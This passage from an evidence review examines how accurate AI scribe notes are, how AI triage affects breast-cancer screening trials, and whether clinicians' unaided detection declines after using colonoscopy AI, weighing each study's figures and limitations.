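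The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale. Their median documentation time fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, although this drop could be due to chance. The study had no comparison group working at the same time without AI, so other changes on the unit may have contributed to both drops.

Studies of AI scribes often rely on clinicians' assessments of the notes. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 notes. Over 80% of the rated notes had no significant errors, but a few had errors that risked serious harm if nobody corrected them. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also based its safety findings on clinicians' audits of their own notes.

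Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with usual documentation in a randomised trial. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes improved some measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. The scribe groups covered 48,349 visits, but the researchers collected error reports through a survey and did not audit the notes.

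### From scribe draft to signed note

Independent audits find errors without relying on the signing doctor. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of AI models then rejected any finding open to reasonable dispute. At least one confirmed error appeared in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% when excluding invented patient identities and dates, which a hospital's own system would often fill in.

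Errors were concentrated in information about allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note described an examination of the rash. The clinician would know this was false if they read that section properly, but a colleague who later relied on the note would not.

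The number of errors found depended greatly on the standard of review. When Fox and colleagues gave the reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error. Hospitals therefore can't compare two products' published error rates unless the same method produced both.

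Two clinicians checked samples of the confirmed errors and upheld 32 of 33. One of them also examined nine possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be real errors. The strict figure is therefore more likely to leave out real errors than to include false ones.

No clinician signed these notes, so the audit shows what a reviewer would have to catch, but not how many errors reviewers catch in practice. The edit studies compare AI scribes' drafts with the final notes, but they describe what clinicians changed and seldom count the errors they left in. The Hospitalist quotes a clinical informatics fellow, Anderson, who overstated this gap by saying that no research had examined the common situation in which a clinician edits an AI scribe's note.

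Results for older speech-recognition software are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, many of that software's errors are wrongly transcribed words that look odd on the page. Mistakes by a scribe based on a language model are less likely to stand out, because it selects what to include and writes its own sentences.

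To measure what share of an AI scribe's errors clinicians catch, researchers could keep every draft, have independent reviewers compare it with the recording, and check which errors remain in the signed note. They would need to avoid telling clinicians which notes they planned to examine, because clinicians might read those notes more carefully than usual.

### How AI drafts compare with human writing

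AI drafts need to be compared with human notes, because a doctor who rejects a draft still has to write the note. Studies comparing unedited AI drafts with human notes disagree about which are better.

Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that notes from 11 AI tools scored as much as 23 points lower on a 50-point scale than notes by 18 human clinicians on the same five cases. But the clinicians were not working in a real clinic, where interruptions and time pressure might have made their notes worse. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from actual appointments and found that the AI's notes scored higher, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI's notes scored higher mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, though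 they were slightly less accurate.

The results for hospital summaries are closer. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital without knowing which were the AI's. The AI's summaries were less complete but more concise. The total scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. They rejected nine of the AI's summaries (3.1%).

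AI seems particularly prone to inventing content. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) found that AI summaries needed less editing than physicians' summaries to approach a quality standard, but contained more invented statements. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own comparison, in which reviewers found unsupported content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Some unsupported content would therefore remain even if hospitals stopped using AI. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* adds that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation.

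A comparison using edited drafts is more relevant to patients, because clinicians are supposed to edit what AI writes. JUCM describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote notes on 50 cases, both manually and by editing AI drafts. On a five-point scale, the edited notes scored higher than the manual ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). The raw AI drafts were slightly more complete (4.34) than the edited notes, so editing apparently removed some useful information. The differences are small, but they suggest that doctors can write better notes with AI even if they miss some of its errors.

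Most of those errors would probably do little harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% omitted something relevant, though GPT-4 is far behind the best models available in late 2026. The average potential for harm was 0.57 on a seven-point scale, but three errors scored four or more, meaning they could have caused permanent harm.

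The average risk may not be as low for messages. A false detail in a discharge summary may have no effect on care, and another clinician may notice it before acting on it. But a reply that mistakes a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug goes straight to the family, who may then keep the child at home.

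## What happens when AI decides how closely each screening scan is read?

Breast-screening programmes can find more cancers even when radiologists look less closely, or not at all, at the scans that AI rates low-risk. Three large studies in Sweden, Germany and Spain reported 15% to 29% more cancers found at screening. Radiologists found very few cancers in the low-risk scans, but none of the studies has yet established how many they missed there.

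In single reading, which is usual in the United States, one radiologist reads each mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. European programmes generally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan and doubtful cases go to a consensus meeting. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more per 2,300. A programme could therefore drop most second readings and miss few additional cancers if it could identify the scans that still need them.

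The best available measure of how many cancers a screening programme misses is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. This number reflects the whole process, since it includes cancers that the AI, the radiologists or both overlooked. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

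Only some interval cancers are reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Others were faint or invisible at the time, or had not yet developed. Counts of interval cancers also leave out slow-growing cancers that radiologists miss in one screening round and find in the next.

An earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection (CAD), shows why such outcomes matter. CAD marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and it spread through American screening in the 2000s. In tests, it had marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. But Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues in which clinics that introduced CAD found no corresponding increase in invasive cancers. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57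 per 1,000 mammograms, an increase that could be due to chance. CAD also raised false alarms and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

### One reader in place of two

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI, and analysed the results for 105,915 of them. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to read the scan before displaying these marks.

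The radiologists could see the score from the start. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that the researchers wanted to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans if they know that cancer is rare among them, and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring scans if they know that it is common there. The researchers were deliberately using the rare-target effect, which will probably also make it harder for radiologists to recognise the few cancers with low scores.

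Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table combines these results with Hernström's figures, and the numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported screening (53,043 women) | Double reading without AI (52,872 women) |
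|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 0.88 times the rate without AI (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in this rate, and it narrowly did so, since the top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

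*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) describes this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the results are also compatible with an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show superiority. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but that difference could also be due to chance.

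Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so without AI, most of the extra 76 would probably not have been found before the next screening round. Finding some of them early may have spared women harsher treatment later, but others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, and the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts did not increase.

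Radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scans had the highest scores, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 136 of the 189 recalled from this category had cancer. These figures show that radiologists prevented many false alarms, but not how many cancers they wrongly dismissed.

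The gain in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more. Greater trust would help them find the cancers it flags but could make them miss more of those it scores low. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could lead to over-reliance.

### A "normal" tag and a warning

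In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Software from the company Vara tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it displayed a warning only after the radiologist had read the scan and judged it unsuspicious. The warning marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

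In the AI group of 260,739 women, the warning appeared 2,233 times and changed the radiologist's decision 1,077 times (48%). The consensus meeting then recalled 541 of these women, of whom 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

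Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading scans tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds on those the AI rated most suspicious. The software could also present the "normal" scans one after another to speed up reading. But the scans tagged as normal were probably easier to read anyway, and the researchers could not time readings without AI, so they can't say how much of the difference the tag caused.

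After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower, which could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so some might never have harmed the women.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI. Some read the "normal" scans in Vara's software and then switched to another program for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment for this, detection was only about 8% higher with AI. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that supported their adjusted figure, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. At least one of the researchers works for Vara.

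### No reader for low-risk scans

The Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, went furthest in reducing human checking. The researchers applied two strategies to the scans of the same 31,301 women in Córdoba, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast*. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara classed scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and no radiologist read them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

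The AI strategy left 19,917 scans unread and cut radiologists' readings by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers, 15.2% more than the 198 found by the standard strategy. The recall rate rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The AI strategy would have recalled about 220 more women to find 30 more cancers.

Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate met the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard reading. OncoDaily reports that it did not, which must be right because the criterion allowed a relative increase of only 5%.

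The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by standard reading. Eleven of those 24 were in scans that the AI strategy left unread, and the other 13 were in scans that two radiologists had read with AI support. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

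The standard strategy also covered every scan, so these women did not depend on the AI strategy alone. That protected them, but it also means the trial can't measure interval cancers for each strategy separately.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading a low-risk scan | One, who sees the score | Two, at least one using software that shows the "normal" tag | None |
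| Share of scans classed as low-risk | 76% (first 80,000 women) | 59% | 64% |
| Change in readings by radiologists | −44.2% | None, as both still read every scan | −63.6% |
| Change in cancers found at screening | +29% | +17.6% | +15.2% |
| Change in recalls | +8%, could be due to chance | −2.5%, could be due to chance | +14.8% |
| Interval cancers | 12% fewer, could be due to chance | Not yet reported | Not measurable for each strategy |

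### Why detection can rise even if readers seldom catch the AI's misses

These results are compatible with the experiments in which Dratsch's radiologists often followed wrong suggestions and Taib's readers missed most of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. They are compatible because the experiments tested readers on cases the AI got wrong, and in the screening studies the AI seldom made errors that a reader of low-risk scans could have corrected.

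Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, only six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group (2.5%) were in low-risk scans. In PRAIM's AI group, 20 of 1,679 cancers (1.2%) were in low-risk scans. In the Spanish trial, the 11 cancers in unread scans made up 4.4% of all those found by either strategy. If radiologists had read those scans and caught all 11, the AI strategy's total would have risen from 228 to 239, a smaller gain than it had already made over standard reading.

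Most of the benefit came from scans that the AI rated as suspicious. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 scans that scored 10, one for every 212 that scored 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. Reserving the second reading for the highest scores directs radiologists' time to the scans where another look is most likely to find cancer. Catching only a small share of the cancers the AI misses therefore does little harm, as in the earlier break-even calculation for an AI with high sensitivity.

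That benefit depends on the AI continuing to work well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI in England's National Health Service. On past mammograms, the AI detected 25.0% of the interval cancers. But when the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold. A similar shift in a screening programme could place more cancers below the low-risk cut-off. Two radiologists might notice some of them, and a single radiologist expecting a normal scan might notice fewer. If no one read the scans, the problem would be discovered mainly through interval cancers months or years later.

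Radiology Business reports in *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* that Elías-Cabot and colleagues recommend automatically checking image quality and continuously monitoring the AI before any programme adopts this approach. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's American clearance nor its European certification covers autonomous use.

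### How many cancers do low-risk scans hide?

MASAI's single readers found six cancers in 30,464 low-risk scans. Their catch rate would be 75% if they missed two visible cancers and 38% if they missed ten. The published results don't break down interval cancers by AI score, so they don't show which rate is closer.

Earlier studies of the same version of Transpara suggest that the number could matter. Lång and colleagues report that 87–90% of cancers found at screening scored 10 in those studies, but only 45% of interval cancers did. More than half of the interval cancers therefore scored low enough that they would have had a single reading in MASAI. Some of those cancers would have been invisible to any reader, and some would have scored 8 or 9, which is above the low-risk range.

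PRAIM offers an indirect test of whether a "normal" tag makes radiologists miss cancers. The software classified every scan, but radiologists who used other programs couldn't see its classifications. Researchers can therefore compare the scans classified as normal between radiologists who could see the tag and those who couldn't.

| Scans the AI classed as normal | At least one radiologist used the AI software | Neither did |
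|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

If the AI group had found cancers at the same rate as the other group, it would have found about 36 instead of 20. The tag may have led radiologists to overlook some of the 16 or so missing cancers. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.31 to just under 1, so the evidence for a difference is borderline. Radiologists in the AI group also referred and recalled women from these scans at least as often as the other group, which is hard to explain if they were passing the scans with little scrutiny. Their choice of which scans to read with the AI could have produced the gap instead.

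In the Spanish trial, two radiologists read each low-risk scan without knowing the AI's score, and they found 11 cancers. Nine were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast from several X-rays. The other two were among roughly 10,800 low-risk scans done with ordinary mammography, a rate of 0.19 per 1,000. MASAI's single readers, who used the same version of the software and knew the score was low, found 0.20 per 1,000. The similarity is reassuring, but it is based on very few cancers, and the trials' populations had different ages and recall rates. The Spanish rate for tomosynthesis was about 1 per 1,000, so leaving those scans unread could miss more cancers.

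ScreenPoint Medical reports that 91% of the 11, or ten, were detected by only one of the two radiologists. A single reader would therefore have found about six on average, even without a low score to lower their suspicion.

Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that MASAI's researchers are now running the same AI on the control group's scans. This will let them make the missing comparison between how radiologists perform on low-risk scans with and without knowing the score. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram. The two analyses could show how many cancers in low-risk scans a second reader would have caught, and how many the single reader missed because of the score.

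In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg points out that MASAI also covers only one screening round. If AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the next round. If they don't, more of the extra cancers may have been harmless. Berg and her colleague Amy Patel add that American programmes usually have only one reader already, so MASAI can't show what would happen if they reduced human reading further.

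A trial in England may provide more evidence. It began in November 2026 and is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If its researchers report interval cancers by AI score, they could measure far more precisely than MASAI can how many cancers are missed in scans the AI scores as low-risk.

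## Does clinicians' own detection decline after they work with AI?

Nobody has established that clinicians' own detection declines after they work with AI. After doctors at four Polish clinics started using AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths than before when they worked without it, but studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline. All three studies concern colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the large bowel with a camera. The AI software marks possible growths on the screen. There is almost no direct evidence for radiology, pathology or general diagnosis.

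### Three kinds of decline

People use the word "deskilling" for three problems. An experienced clinician may lose an ability, while a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire it. A clinician who still has the ability may also make less effort when the AI is off, perhaps because they are used to waiting for a prompt.

| Problem | What unaided performance would look like |
|---|---|
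| Loss of a skill | Worse than before AI, even when the clinician tries hard, and slow to recover after the AI is gone |
| Failure to acquire a skill | Worse than that of trainees who have done as many cases without AI |
| Lower effort | Worse in routine work but normal on a test, and quick to recover |

A fall in detection during ordinary work could come from lost skill or lower effort. To tell them apart, researchers could give recorded cases to the same clinicians, who will have a reason to do their best on a test. They could also measure effort more directly, in colonoscopy usually by withdrawal time, the minutes the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back.

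Studies of trainees need a comparison group, because trainees normally improve with practice. A trainee's detection could rise every month and still be lower than it would have been without AI.

### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were part of a trial that assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, with the software switching on or off automatically. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give staff time to get used to the AI.

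The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, examinations without it | After AI arrived, examinations with it |
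|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma or cancer found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the earlier rate. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

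#### Other explanations for the fall

The patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age fell from 62 to 59. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones, and the adjustment for age used only those two groups. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

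Some evidence counts against this explanation. The share of men rose, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. Detection also fell separately among older women, younger women and younger men.

Detection in the examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20%, so detection with AI should have been about 34% if neither the patients nor the endoscopists had changed. Fewer adenomas among the patients would lower detection both with and without AI. A real decline in the endoscopists' performance could do the same if the AI only partly made up for it.

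A heavier workload could also explain the decline, since the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period. Hurried endoscopists would probably have spent less time inspecting the bowel, but the study had no withdrawal times to check this. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this an important gap. She also points out that it is unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI. If staff had tended to book patients likely to have adenomas on days with AI, detection on the other days would have fallen without any change in skill.

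Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres where they had been highest before AI (29.4% and 39.7%). Based on the published counts, they fell by only 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two. The fall also varied among endoscopists, from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the shortfall in detections. A general effect of AI would probably be more even, although results for such small groups are unreliable.

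#### Skill or effort?

Detection fell so quickly that lost skill is unlikely to be the explanation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone is unlikely to have changed the skills of such experienced doctors within a few months. By the same reasoning, a few months of part-time AI use is unlikely to have erased those skills.

Lower effort fits better and is close to the researchers' own explanation, that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. But that study measured eye movements while the AI was on, so it can't show whether endoscopists keep searching less after it is switched off.

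The drop in detection seems to have been mostly in less dangerous growths. Endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before AI and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers before and eight after. There were too few of these cases to rule out a substantial change in detecting advanced disease.

An expert quoted by Scimex called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Budzyń and two of his co-authors were more cautious in their reply to letters about the study, describing it as hypothesis-generating. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the endoscopists had reallocated their skills. With AI detecting growths, a doctor might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or on deciding which growths matter. This is plausible, but the study did not record where the endoscopists directed their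 attention.

### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Matching patients with similar characteristics left 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without.

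They tracked performance with cumulative summation, which plots a running total of successes and failures against a target, so a lasting change in performance changes the slope of the line. They split the endoscopists into those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced and those who had found them in fewer, and analysed each group separately.

In examinations without AI, the high detectors improved over the three years and the low detectors showed no significant change. Regression to the mean would have lowered the high detectors' rates, so it can't explain their improvement.

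However, the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The study also could not show whether the high detectors would have improved even more without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, notes that the study excluded beginners and that its team included developers of the AI, but still calls the results robust evidence against deskilling. The editorial also states that the Polish decline occurred mainly in less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were experienced.

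A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), cites other figures from the Japanese data. Endoscopists found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and they found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

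Invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so a simpler explanation for such a large gap could be that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. If so, the unaided detection rates would make the endoscopists look more skilled than they were. That would not by itself explain a rate that held up over time, unless the difference between the patients grew.

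### What happened after AI was removed in Norway

The most informative study so far is a trial at three Norwegian clinics, because its endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 endoscopists between November 2021 and June 2025. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

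The outcome was the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm, judged by eye. This measure is quicker to record than the adenoma detection rate because it needs no laboratory result, but researchers have tested it less.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
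| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it, but neither group was clearly better or worse after it was removed. The less experienced group's detection rate was higher after removal than before, mainly because the endoscopists who found more growths did more of the later examinations. The odds ratio adjusts for this. Three members of the group did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after removal.

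For the experienced group, the confidence interval rules out a lasting fall of more than about five percentage points. A persistent effect as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. AI also did not improve this group's detection while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much, in which case their own detection would have had little reason to decline.

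Because every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order, other changes over time could have hidden a decline. The less experienced group's last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and they would normally have improved in that time.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review published in September 2026, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent. But the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on some days when their work without it was measured, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. Lower effort would produce this pattern more readily than lost skill. The Japanese result is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, since the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working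 with AI and without it.

### Large studies that did not test unaided detection

Some studies track detection for months after clinicians start using AI but don't test how well they detect without it. *Long-term impact of artificial intelligence on colorectal adenoma detection in high-risk colonoscopy* (Chow, Bell and colleagues, 2024) covered 1,008 colonoscopies at a California hospital. The patients had symptoms, a positive screening test or another reason to expect a growth. The adenoma detection rate was 38.1% before AI and between 39.5% and 42.0% in three periods over the following year, differences that could be due to chance.

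Chow and colleagues chose these periods partly to look for over-reliance, but AI was part of the standard procedure throughout the later periods. If endoscopists had become worse at detection on their own, the AI could have made up the difference and kept the detection rate the same.

The largest study has the same limitation. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The researchers didn't know which examinations had used AI, and they write that any deskilling "remains undetermined".

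The study also surveyed 124 endoscopists, a quarter of whom worried about relying too much on AI, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But people are poor judges of what they fail to see, so the survey can't show whether detection has declined.

### Trainees

Trainees may be more vulnerable than experienced doctors because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that endoscopists using AI look for its markings instead of for growths, and that trainees may never develop the search habits of the best endoscopists.

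The only direct comparison found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. Training required at least 500 supervised procedures. The study then examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training.

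| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile (flat-based) growths found | 12.5% of examinations | 7.1% of examinations |
| Typical withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the first group learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The longer withdrawal times support this, although times were missing for 38% of examinations.

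The comparison covers 6,000 examinations but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. The researchers' confidence intervals treat each patient as independent evidence, which makes the comparison look stronger than it is. They cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With that much variation, one or two unusually careful doctors in the AI group could account for the whole gap. The study gives some reason to doubt that AI always prevents trainees from learning, but it is far too small to show that AI makes them better.

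*Training future endoscopists* surveyed American trainees, and 72% of those who answered agreed or somewhat agreed that AI raises adenoma detection. The survey measured opinion, and most of its questions on quality were about examinations that used AI.

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight radiology trainees score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on demand, and with AI built into their software. The comparison shows how AI changes trainees' scores while it is available. To test whether it changes what they learn, researchers would have to measure trainees' unaided scores before and after a long period of AI use, and compare the change with that in trainees who never had AI.

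### Evidence outside colonoscopy

Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026, and the only direct evidence he found on how clinicians perform unaided after using AI came from the Polish study. He missed the Japanese and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, so his review understates the evidence for that procedure. Those studies don't change his conclusion that nobody has shown a loss of unaided performance in other specialties.

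| Study | Unaided performance after AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Measured between days with AI | Fell |
| Okumura and colleagues | Measured between examinations with AI | Held steady or improved |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Measured after AI was removed | No clear change |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Measured after training with AI | Higher than after training without it |
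| Chow and colleagues | Not measured | Detection with AI stayed level |
| Dominitz and colleagues | Not measured | Detection rose where AI was available |
| *Training future endoscopists* | Not measured | Opinions only |

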